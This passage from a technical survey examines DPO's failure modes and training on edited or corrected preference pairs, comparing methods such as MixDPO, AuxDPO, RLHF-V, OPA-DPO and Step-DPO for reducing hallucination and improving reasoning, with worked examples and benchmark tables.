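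In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort the pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between the two answers' quality ratings, which can be small even if the texts have little in common. DPO worked worse on pairs with smaller differences, so their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with larger differences and then SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% for DPO to 14.42%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. Extending SFT to about half of the dataset reduced the AlpacaEval score to 3.80%, almost the same as before preference training. These results therefore don't support replacing DPO with SFT in general. A pair that differs by only a small edit may also have a large difference in quality, and MixDPO would then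 still use DPO on it.

Other papers trace the problem to DPO's objective. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward, which is not normalised and so does not account for answers outside the training pairs, and adds a term to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of following the gradient of the gap between them.

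### DPO as a misspecified estimator

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can lower the best answer's probability even if training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, with unlimited data from a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent every possible distribution over answers. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so it can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward is not among them, DPO is fitting a model that can't contain the truth, which statisticians call misspecification.

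DPO then finds the expressible reward that best predicts the judge's choices. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of expressible rewards, it minimises

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{a,a'} \,\|\, p^{r}_{a,a'}\big) \quad \text{over } r \in \mathcal{R}.$$

Here $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of times the data compares answers $a$ and $a'$, $p^*_{a,a'}$ describes the judge's choices between them, and $p^{r}_{a,a'}$ describes the choices that reward $r$ predicts. The result depends on which pairs the data contains.

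The example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can raise the first answer's probability relative to the third's only by lowering the probability of the second, which is the best answer. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO increases $\theta$. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.88. If most comparisons were between the first and second answers, DPO would lower $\theta$ and improve the policy. The older two-step method, with a correct reward model, would also improve the policy, because it optimises the average reward over everything the policy writes.

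This differs from the problem in the "No" and "Never" example. Two coordinates are enough to represent any distribution over that example's three tokens, so the model could have kept "No" probable. It failed because the only pair didn't include "Yes", and the gradient followed the direction that widened the gap fastest. Adding pairs that prefer "No" to "Yes" would fix that example. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the data already includes all three comparisons, and the outcome depends on their proportions. Both problems may affect a dataset of edited pairs, since it compares each answer only with a close copy and provides little information about how either ranks against anything else.

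Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training answer an extra adjustable number, which the loss adds to its implicit reward. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. A penalty limits them to differences in reward that would not change the best policy the model can reach. The researchers tested AuxDPO with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model's accuracy was 25.37% before training. The table gives its accuracy after training on UltraFeedback and after training on MMLU-Pro's own right and wrong answers.

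| Loss | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

The researchers measured how often three models ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. DPO-Positive beat DPO in eight of twelve comparisons, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve. Neither training set consisted of minimal edits, so the gains may be a different size on minimally edited pairs.

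## Human corrections of errors in image descriptions

A vision-language model takes a picture along with the prompt and answers in text. These models often hallucinate, which here means describing things the picture doesn't show. The errors tend to be local, such as the wrong number of chairs in an otherwise accurate paragraph, so a person can often fix one by changing a few words. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of edited pairs made this way.

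The 1,400 prompts came partly from an existing dataset and partly from GPT-4, which wrote requests for image descriptions. Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, answered them, and human annotators rewrote only the segments that were wrong. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes such as color, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other things. The annotators had to fix errors, not make the answers clearer or more engaging, so these pairs are probably much closer to minimal edits than GPT-4-turbo's revisions of Llama 3's answers.

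### The case against ranking whole answers

Yu and colleagues split the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behavior people want, such as describing the picture accurately. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, such as frequent use of a particular word, that happens to occur with the preferred answers but isn't why people prefer them. A model that learns $Y_s$ will optimize for the wrong goal. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. It averages out over many pairs, but the model needs more data to learn $Y_p$ because of it.

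Rankings of independent answers contain all three parts. Two descriptions can also be hard to rank when one gets the objects right and the other gets the positions right, and a ranking can't supply a fact that both get wrong. A correction supplies that fact and leaves the rest of the wording alone, so Yu and colleagues argue that it isolates $Y_p$.

The argument is convincing for $Y_n$ but too strong for $Y_s$, because an editor's habits always appear in the corrected description. For example, if annotators usually delete doubtful objects, each pair with such a deletion also trains the model to mention fewer objects.

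### Giving the changed words more weight

Yu and colleagues' version of DPO, dense DPO, replaces the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities with a weighted average:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{changed}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

$N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones, and it stops longer answers from getting larger scores. This score replaces the answer's log-probability in the DPO loss, for both the policy and the reference model. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 0.5.

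Suppose the model writes "Two dogs sleep on the sofa." and an annotator changes "dogs" to "cats". Counting the full stop, each sentence has six unchanged tokens and one changed token, so $N = 6 + 5 = 11$. The changed word gets 5/11 of the weight (45%), compared with 1/7 (14%) if all tokens were weighted equally. If training raises the log-probability of "cats" by 1, the corrected sentence's implicit reward rises by $0.5 \times 5/11 = 0.23$. The same increase for "sofa" adds 0.05. In plain DPO with the same $\beta$, either increase would add 0.5.

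As with the weights in BMC, the words after the edit still count, but each has only a fifth of the changed word's weight. Dividing by $N$ can also keep the pushes on a shared word from canceling. If the annotator had written "small gray cats", $N$ would be 21 for the corrected sentence and still 11 for the original, so the shared first word, "Two", would get an upward push of 1/21 and a downward push of 1/11. The mismatch is much smaller in a 64-word description.

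### Fewer errors, and somewhat less detail

Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about pictures with human answers. Preference training on the corrections then took seven passes and less than an hour on eight GPUs. The table compares the resulting model, also called RLHF-V, with Muffin, GPT-4V and LLaVA-RLHF, another team's model trained on 10,000 human rankings. Object HalBench checks the objects in detailed descriptions against a list of what each picture contains. For MHumanEval, human annotators mark errors of every kind in a model's responses to 146 questions and requests for descriptions. The last column is GPT-4's score for detailed descriptions on LLaVA Bench.

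| Model | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object (%) | MHumanEval: answers with any error (%) | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 50.5 | 74.7 | 79.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 102.5 |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination that the abstract reports is for objects on MHumanEval. The share of answers with any error fell by 26%.

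Some of the improvement may come from less detailed answers. The score for detailed descriptions fell by 4.4 points, and GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, which gave it more chances to be wrong. But on MMHal-Bench, which consists mostly of short questions, GPT-4 rated RLHF-V's answers as more informative than Muffin's (40.0 compared with 33.4).

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the model's answers more detailed by fine-tuning it on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V. It then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its MHumanEval answers with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly higher than Muffin's. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to give details that it couldn't recognize reliably.

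Another test looked at objects that are common in a type of scene, such as people in a street, which models tend to mention even when they are absent. Across four types of scene, RLHF-V's hallucination rate for such objects was 1.7 percentage points higher in the matching scene than on average, compared with 9.2 points for LLaVA 1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues conclude that corrections teach a model where reasonable generalization ends. But RLHF-V's average rate was also far lower. Relative to these averages, the rate rose by 43% for RLHF-V, 42% for LLaVA 1.5 and 88% for GPT-4V. The corrected model therefore seems to make fewer errors of this kind, but familiar scenes still increase its error rate by about the same proportion as LLaVA 1.5's.

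### How much came from the corrections

The ablations separate the steps of training. All figures are percentages of MHumanEval answers.

| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with dense DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

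The first column corresponds to errors in 109, 95, 84 and 81 of the 146 answers. Of the total improvement of 28 answers, 14 came from VQAv2, which involved no preference training. The corrections account for 11 and the weighting for 3.

The other columns show that fine-tuning on VQAv2 reduced errors in numbers but not in objects or positions, while the corrections reduced all three.

The evidence for the weights is much weaker. A difference of 3 answers could easily be chance, and the weights made errors in position rarer but errors in number more common. Plain DPO also doesn't divide by $N$, so the comparison tests two changes at once. Image preparation mattered at least as much. When Yu and colleagues trained with randomly cropped pictures, which can cut out an object that the text still mentions, the error rate was 59.6%.

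Later work on a related method also found a small effect. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), removing the extra weight on key entities increased hallucination by 2.6%, while removing the preferences between responses increased it by 11.9%.

### Corrections compared with rankings

To compare the two kinds of feedback, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 ranked pairs about hallucination from the LLaVA-RLHF project. Errors fell faster as they added corrections than as they added the same number of rankings. Training on only 200 corrected answers lowered the hallucination rate about as much as training on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs.

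The form of the feedback may not be the only reason for this large difference. The ranked pairs came from another project, which collected them to train a different model, whereas the corrected answers were Muffin's own. Rankings of Muffin's samples would have made the comparison fairer. A corrected answer also carries more information than a ranking. With an average of 2.65 corrected segments each, 200 answers contain about 530 corrections.

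The corrections helped other models less. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on them, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested LLaVA 1.5 7B. Before training, the model invented objects in 54.5% of its answers on Object HalBench. The table gives the rate after training on three kinds of pairs, all for prompts from the RLHF-V dataset.

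| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Answers with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original answer by another model | 28.5 |
| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5 sample | 25.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 sample | LLaVA 1.5 sample | 10.1 |

For the last row, a larger open model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, checked each claim in the samples, and the sample with fewer rejected claims was preferred. LLaVA 1.5 7B's own samples were clearly the best training data, but the model had written none of the answers that people corrected. The released dataset contains answers from five other models, with Muffin contributing 38.7%, and *RLAIF-V* reports that LLaVA 1.5's scores across types of question had almost no correlation with Muffin's. In the middle row, the correction and the sample started as separate answers, so they aren't an edited pair either. The experiment therefore shows that corrections transfer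 poorly between models, but it doesn't test the broader objection that a corrected answer is off-policy even for the model that wrote the original.

### Marking errors without correcting them

An annotator can also mark what is wrong without supplying a replacement. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used such marks to train reward models for a small text-only model that answers questions from given passages. One reward model checks each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another checks each sentence for factual errors, and a third scores the whole answer for completeness. During reinforcement learning, the reward at token $t$ is

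$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

$R_k$ is the score from reward model $k$ for segment $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token, where the policy receives the reward. With weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, a relevant but false sentence gets a reward of $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$.

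The main difference from a correction is that marking "dogs" as wrong doesn't give the model the right word, "cats". The policy has to produce that word itself before a reward model can score it highly. But a reward model can score any number of new samples, while a correction applies to one answer. Wu and colleagues also had annotators write corrected versions, but they didn't compare their method with preference training on those corrections.

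People rated the resulting answers better than those from training on whole-answer preferences in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%. A separate experiment on toxic language gives cleaner evidence that the location of feedback matters, because the same classifier scored both whole texts and individual sentences. Training on whole-text scores reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training on sentence scores reduced it to 0.081.

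Wu and colleagues' data also support the claim that whole answers are hard to rank. Their reward model for overall preference matched people's choices on only 57.2% of pairs, while the one for factual errors judged 77.8% of sentences correctly. But annotators needed about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, about as long as they needed to compare all six pairs among four answers. If the same ratio held for image descriptions, 200 corrections would take as long as about 1,200 pairwise comparisons, so the advantage Yu and colleagues found would be much smaller per hour of work than per item.

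More recent methods combine local feedback with fresh samples. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that gives each sampled answer a single score. The model made fewer errors mainly by saying less, and the number of facts in its detailed descriptions fell from 41.6 to 31.7. Their method instead scores each part of a sentence separately. It penalizes parts that mention an invented object, rewards those that mention only real objects, and slightly penalizes those that mention no objects. This preserved the number of facts and raised a combined score for accuracy and coverage on MS COCO, a standard image collection, from 73.2 to 79.6, while GRPO lowered it to 66.5.

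*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how precisely the penalty should target an error in text. It gives each wrong token a penalty of 1 and divides an equal total reward among the tokens of correct claims. If an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 60 correct ones, each correct token gets $3/60 = 0.05$. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 53.6 on financial questions, on a measure that multiplies faithfulness by informativeness. Penalizing the whole claim around each error reduced the score to 38.6, and removing the reward for correct tokens reduced it to 28.2. Precise targeting made far more difference here than the segment weights did in RLHF-V, perhaps because an edited pair already shows where the error is by leaving most of the text unchanged.

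## Corrected answers that the model would not have written

An editor may correct an answer with words the model would hardly ever choose. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that a model barely learns from such corrections through DPO, because the reference model assigns them too little probability. Their method, On-Policy Alignment (OPA-DPO), first fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers to make them more likely, then runs DPO.

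### The support argument

The argument rests on the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived. Each answer contributes $\pi_\theta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the divergence. If the policy gives an answer a fixed positive probability while the reference model's probability for it shrinks towards zero, this term grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on this objective can never learn an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability.

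Taken literally, this rules out nothing. A language model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so every possible text is in the support. The word "never" holds only in the limit. For real text, what matters is how much reward it takes to outweigh a low starting probability, and the known form of the best policy $\pi^*$ gives the amount:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\Big)$$

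The corrected sentence about Australia's capital started out 16 times less probable than the original. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of $0.1 \times \ln 16 = 0.28$ makes the two equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference corresponds to a judge who prefers the correction only 57% of the time. The official mathematics solutions in Yan and colleagues' experiment were about $10^{47}$ times less probable than the model's own answers at a length of 100 tokens. Making them equally likely takes a reward difference of 10.8, which corresponds to a judge who prefers the official solution 99.998% of the time. The KL penalty, a minor obstacle for a small edit, is therefore a serious one for text from elsewhere.

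DPO also never calculates the divergence. If the correction is always labeled as the preferred answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, no matter how improbable the correction was at the start. In practice, the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the model moves.

Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its reference probability is above a small fixed threshold. A fixed threshold works badly for long answers. If a model typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.70, a 100-token answer it has just written has a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

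### The shrinking gradient weight

Yang and colleagues also describe how the failure would happen during training. The DPO gradient contains the factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which starts at 1/2 for every pair. Unlikely tokens have large gradients, so an improbable preferred answer gains log-probability quickly. This raises its implicit reward and pushes the factor towards zero before the answer is likely enough for the model to write.

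Suppose a corrected answer has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.24, the rejected answer's probability doesn't change, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor reaches 0.05 when the corrected answer's log-probability has risen by 29.4. The whole answer is then about six trillion times more probable than before, but the model would still almost never write it word for word. This supports Yang and colleagues. However, the model only needs to name the right object in the next picture, not reproduce the correction, and a rise of 29.4 substantially increases the typical token's probability, from 0.24 to 0.32.

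*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument in a stronger but incorrect form. It claims that the preferred answer's implicit reward goes to infinity as its reference probability goes to zero, which would make the gradient vanish. But every implicit reward is zero when training starts, however improbable the answer.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues tested their remedy on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA 1.5. They had the model answer the prompts from 4,800 items in the RLAIF-V dataset, then gave GPT-4V the picture, the model's answer and the dataset's preferred answer. They call the preferred answer the ground truth, although the preferred answers in RLAIF-V are also sampled from a model.

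GPT-4V worked through each answer sentence by sentence. It copied the sentence, scored its accuracy from 1 to 4, named the type of error, and rewrote only what was wrong. It was instructed to keep as much of the original as possible but could add missing information where necessary. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA describes a man playing a video game in a living room. GPT-4V replaced a "potted plant" with a vase of flowers on the mantel and added a sentence about Christmas decorations that LLaVA had not mentioned. GPT-4V also hallucinated some of its feedback on the picture.

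Training had two phases:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and ground-truth answers, for two passes with a starting learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.
2. DPO for four passes with a starting learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, and the original answer is rejected in favour of both the correction and the ground truth.

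The loss in the second phase has two further terms. One trains the model to give a good answer a higher probability with the intact picture than with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked. The other, an anchor, discourages the model from lowering the probability of the preferred answers.

The loss also weights each sentence by GPT-4V's score, to concentrate training on the errors. But the paper lists a weight of 2.5 for a sentence without errors and 1.0 for one that is totally wrong, which does the opposite and may be a misprint. Removing these weights, along with a similar set for errors in reading the image, raised the hallucination rate by only 1.0 point for the 7B model and 1.8 points for the 13B model.

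### Results with and without each phase

The main test was AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 pictures, each with a detailed list of what it contains. Its hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that mention something that isn't in the picture, and its coverage is the share of the listed objects that the descriptions mention. All figures are percentages.

| Training | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination rate | 13B: coverage |
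|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Combining fine-tuning with DPO clearly works best for both model sizes, but it is harder to say whether it works for the reason given. For the 7B model, DPO alone reduced hallucination by 12.1 points and fine-tuning alone by 11.5, which doesn't fit the claim that models learn almost nothing from corrections through DPO. The two together reduced it by 23.1 points, about the sum of the separate reductions. Proportionally, though, DPO did do better after fine-tuning, removing 50% of the remaining hallucinations, compared with 35% when used alone.

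The 13B model fits the theory better. DPO lowered its hallucination rate by 4.3 points when it started from the original model and by 8.6 when it started from the fine-tuned one. The pattern was similar when Yang and colleagues doubled the data from 2,400 items to 4,800. The hallucination rate after DPO alone fell from 26.8% to 22.6% for the 7B model, but rose from 25.6% to 27.5% for the 13B model.

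A more basic weakness of the comparison is that leaving out the fine-tuning removes a whole phase of training. Fine-tuning makes the corrected answers more likely, as the theory requires, but it also trains the model directly on 4,800 corrections and 4,800 ground-truth answers. A better control would fine-tune on half of the corrections and run DPO on the other half, or give DPO alone a higher learning rate and more passes.

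### What happened to the likelihoods

More direct evidence comes from 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. Yang and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token of the revised versions hardly changed after DPO alone but rose markedly after fine-tuning followed by DPO.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far each phase moved the model on these answers, as an average KL divergence per token. For the 7B model, DPO moved the original model by 0.039 and the fine-tuned model by 0.025, while fine-tuning alone moved the original by 0.276. The 13B figures show the same pattern, at 0.044, 0.036 and 0.174. They infer that the KL constraint keeps plain DPO from reaching the corrected answers. But DPO moved the model no further once fine-tuning had made those answers likely, so their low starting probability can't fully explain why DPO moves the model so little.

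A simpler explanation is that DPO took small steps. Its learning rate started at a twentieth of the rate for fine-tuning. The batch sizes imply that DPO made about eight times as many updates, but these offset less than half of the difference. The rise in likelihood after both phases is also unsurprising, since fine-tuning trains the model to produce corrected answers of this kind.

The flat likelihoods are also hard to reconcile with the shrinking gradient weight. If the corrected answers barely became more likely, their implicit rewards stayed near zero, and the weight could have collapsed only if the rejected answers became much less likely. A correction can also succeed without much change in the average over all tokens. If an edit changes 5 tokens in 100 and training makes each of them 2.7 times more likely, the average log-probability rises by only 0.05.

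### Corrections that worked without the extra phase

Several other methods have trained the same models on corrected answers without fine-tuning on them first. HSA-DPO is the most successful of these. Its developers used proprietary models to label errors in a small set of descriptions, sentence by sentence, and trained a detector on the labels. A pipeline then detects and rewrites faulty sentences to make preference pairs, and the DPO loss takes the severity of each error into account. Yang and colleagues class its preferred answers as off-policy, along with those of RLHF-V. Their comparison for LLaVA 1.5 13B includes these results:

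| Method | Preferred answers | Training items | Hallucination rate (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 1,400 | 25.1 | 46.1 |
| HSA-DPO | AI corrections | 8,000 | 13.4 | 47.3 |
| OPA-DPO | AI corrections and ground truth | 4,800 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

HSA-DPO and OPA-DPO differ by about 6 descriptions out of 1,004. The share of mentioned objects that are invented is slightly lower with HSA-DPO, at 2.1% compared with 2.4% for OPA-DPO. If DPO could hardly learn from corrections without the extra phase, HSA-DPO should have ended up near the 27.5% that Yang and colleagues got from DPO alone.

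The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because HSA-DPO used more data and its figures come from its own developers, while Yang and colleagues tested OPA-DPO themselves. OPA-DPO did better on the short questions of MMHal-Bench, with a hallucination rate of 39% compared with HSA-DPO's 48%. Fine-tuning first may therefore save data or help on some kinds of question, but it isn't necessary.

Corrections don't always help. HA-DPO, which trains on rewrites by GPT-4, left the 7B model at 35.6% on AMBER, slightly worse than before training. Scores differ more among the methods that use corrections than they improve with the extra phase, so how well the editor and the loss work probably matters more than whether the preferred answers are on-policy.

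### Preferred answers from the model itself

Two later papers extend the support argument and replace the corrections with answers that the model generates itself. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that a model's most likely wrong token remains the most likely token after off-policy training. The proof treats training as imitation of one target token, with only the output layer adjustable, and shows only that the wrong token stays more likely than every token except the target. In the example about Australia, training on "Canberra" would leave "Sydney" more likely than "Melbourne", but "Canberra" could still overtake "Sydney", which is the purpose of the correction. The proof also states that the wrong token's lead over the other non-target tokens never shrinks. That can't be right, because the probabilities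 of all non-target tokens approach zero as the target's approaches one.

Yu, Xu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they trained LLaVA 1.5 7B in two rounds. In the first, the preferred answers were ground-truth answers from existing datasets. In the second, the model wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a classifier picked the one least likely to contain a hallucination as the preferred answer and the one most likely to as the rejected answer. They dropped prompts whose answers were all faulty or all clean. To test the effect of on-policy data, they repeated the second round with the same rejected answers but used ground-truth answers in place of the model's own clean ones.

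| Stage | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object (%) | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 48.67 | 50 |
| Second round, ground-truth answers preferred | 24.33 | 48 |
| Second round, the model's own clean answers preferred | 13.67 | 34 |

The model's own answers were much better training data than the ground-truth answers. Training on the ground-truth answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, although Yu, Xu and colleagues describe this kind of correction as infeasible with off-policy data. The ground-truth answers were not edits of the model's own and shared little of their wording, so they were more like Yan and colleagues' official solutions than corrected copies. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an edit of the same rejected answer would have worked.

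On AMBER, the full method was no better than OPA-DPO. Yu, Xu and colleagues report that its hallucination rates were 13.6% for the 7B model and 12.8% for the 13B model, while OPA-DPO's were 11.4% and 12.6%, so selecting from the model's own answers evidently isn't the only way to get rates this low.

Zhang and colleagues compare self-generated pairs directly with human corrections. The model produces the preferred answer from an enlarged view of the area it is attending to, and the rejected answer from a view with that area partly erased. Further pairs come from clean and noisy versions of the picture. The prompts come from the RLHF-V dataset, but the method does not use the dataset's human corrections. The table gives AMBER hallucination rates in percent.

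| Model | Before training | DPO on human corrections | Self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

(The paper's ablations give 29.27 instead of 26.7 for LLaVA with the full method.)

Human corrections had almost no effect here, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a gap between the corrections and the policy's own outputs. On a measure of how strongly LLaVA already favours the preferred answer, the human-corrected pairs averaged −58.52, compared with 12.35 and 45.58 for the two kinds of self-generated pairs. This difference is partly due to the method, which discards self-generated pairs whose two answers differ too much in probability.

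The corrections in RLHF-V are also edits of other models' answers, so for LLaVA and Qwen both sides of each pair are off-policy. But in the same comparison, LLaVA reached 27.3% on the same human corrections with V-DPO, a version of DPO that gives the image more influence. This is within a point of the result with self-generated pairs. It counts against the explanation, because it shows that much of what plain DPO failed to learn from these corrections could be learned with a different loss.

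### Whether the models only say less

OPA-DPO lowered coverage by 3.7 points for the 7B model and 3.6 for the 13B model, so part of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer things. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes models somewhat conservative. In one example, a young man sits on some steps looking at his phone, and the trained model describes his sweatshirt, his backpack and the graffiti but not the phone. But scores on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, didn't fall (83.0 to 83.2 for the 7B model and 82.9 to 85.5 for the 13B model).

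Coverage rose during fine-tuning on the corrections, so this phase didn't cause the drop. The term that compares intact and masked pictures explains much of it. Without that term, coverage was 50.7% for the 7B model and 53.1% for the 13B model, and the hallucination rates were still only 15.4% and 16.9%. However, those models repeated their last words endlessly in about one answer in six. When Yang and colleagues instead made the term five times as strong, the 7B model's hallucination rate fell to 9.3% and its coverage to 43.5%.

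Long and colleagues applied OPA-DPO to a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and scored it by the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are actually in the image. On AMBER, the score fell from 76.5 to 67.8. Before training, coverage was 64.0% and 4.9% of the mentioned objects were invented. If the retrained model invented objects no more often than before, its coverage must have dropped to between 51% and 53%. If coverage had stayed the same, 28% of the mentioned objects would have to be invented, which is very unlikely after training against hallucination. OPA-DPO therefore almost certainly reduced this model's coverage, and by far more than it reduced LLaVA 1.5's.

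Training on a model's own answers does not always have this effect. GRPO reduced the combined score to 69.9, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it to 61.1. But plain DPO, whose pairs also came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, raised it to 77.7. Long and colleagues class plain DPO as off-policy only because its dataset stays fixed during training.

The results depended on the reward. When Long and colleagues gave each answer a single score that only penalised invented objects, the share of invented objects fell to 4%, but coverage of real objects collapsed. When the score also counted coverage, the model mentioned more real objects, but up to 17% of the objects it mentioned were invented. Their own method also trains on fresh samples but scores parts of sentences separately, and it raised the combined score to 82.8.

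## Pairs built at one reasoning step or one token

A developer who knows where a model's answer went wrong can have the model try again from just before that point. The old and new answers form a pair with the same opening, and both can end soon after they diverge. The loss then excludes the repeated later text that can make small edits fail under whole-answer DPO.

### Resampling the first wrong step

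Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, did this for mathematics, one reasoning step at a time. Most wrong solutions start correctly, so rejecting a whole solution also penalises sound steps. They built each pair in three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order. The first wrong one becomes the rejected step.
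3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer and take the first step of one as the preferred step.

A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, so a person or GPT-4 may also need to check the preferred steps, but nobody has to write a correction.

The loss is ordinary DPO, with the problem and the correct steps so far as the prompt and the two versions of the next step as the answers. The terms for a shared opening would cancel even if it were part of the answers, so the only real difference from a whole-answer edit is that the loss stops at the end of that step.

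One of their pairs concerns the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ and $2104$ leave the same remainder when divided by 12. After three correct steps, the model has −2505 and needs to turn it into a positive number. The rejected step calculates −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 rather than 15. Changing that one number would have repaired the step, but the preferred step instead divides −2505 by 12 and works from the remainder to get 3. The pair therefore resembles two independent samples from the same starting point more than a minimal edit.

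### Gains on mathematics

Lai and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 299,000 solutions, then trained them on about 10,000 step pairs. The table gives accuracy on the 5,000 test problems in MATH.

| Model | Before step pairs (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 64.7 |

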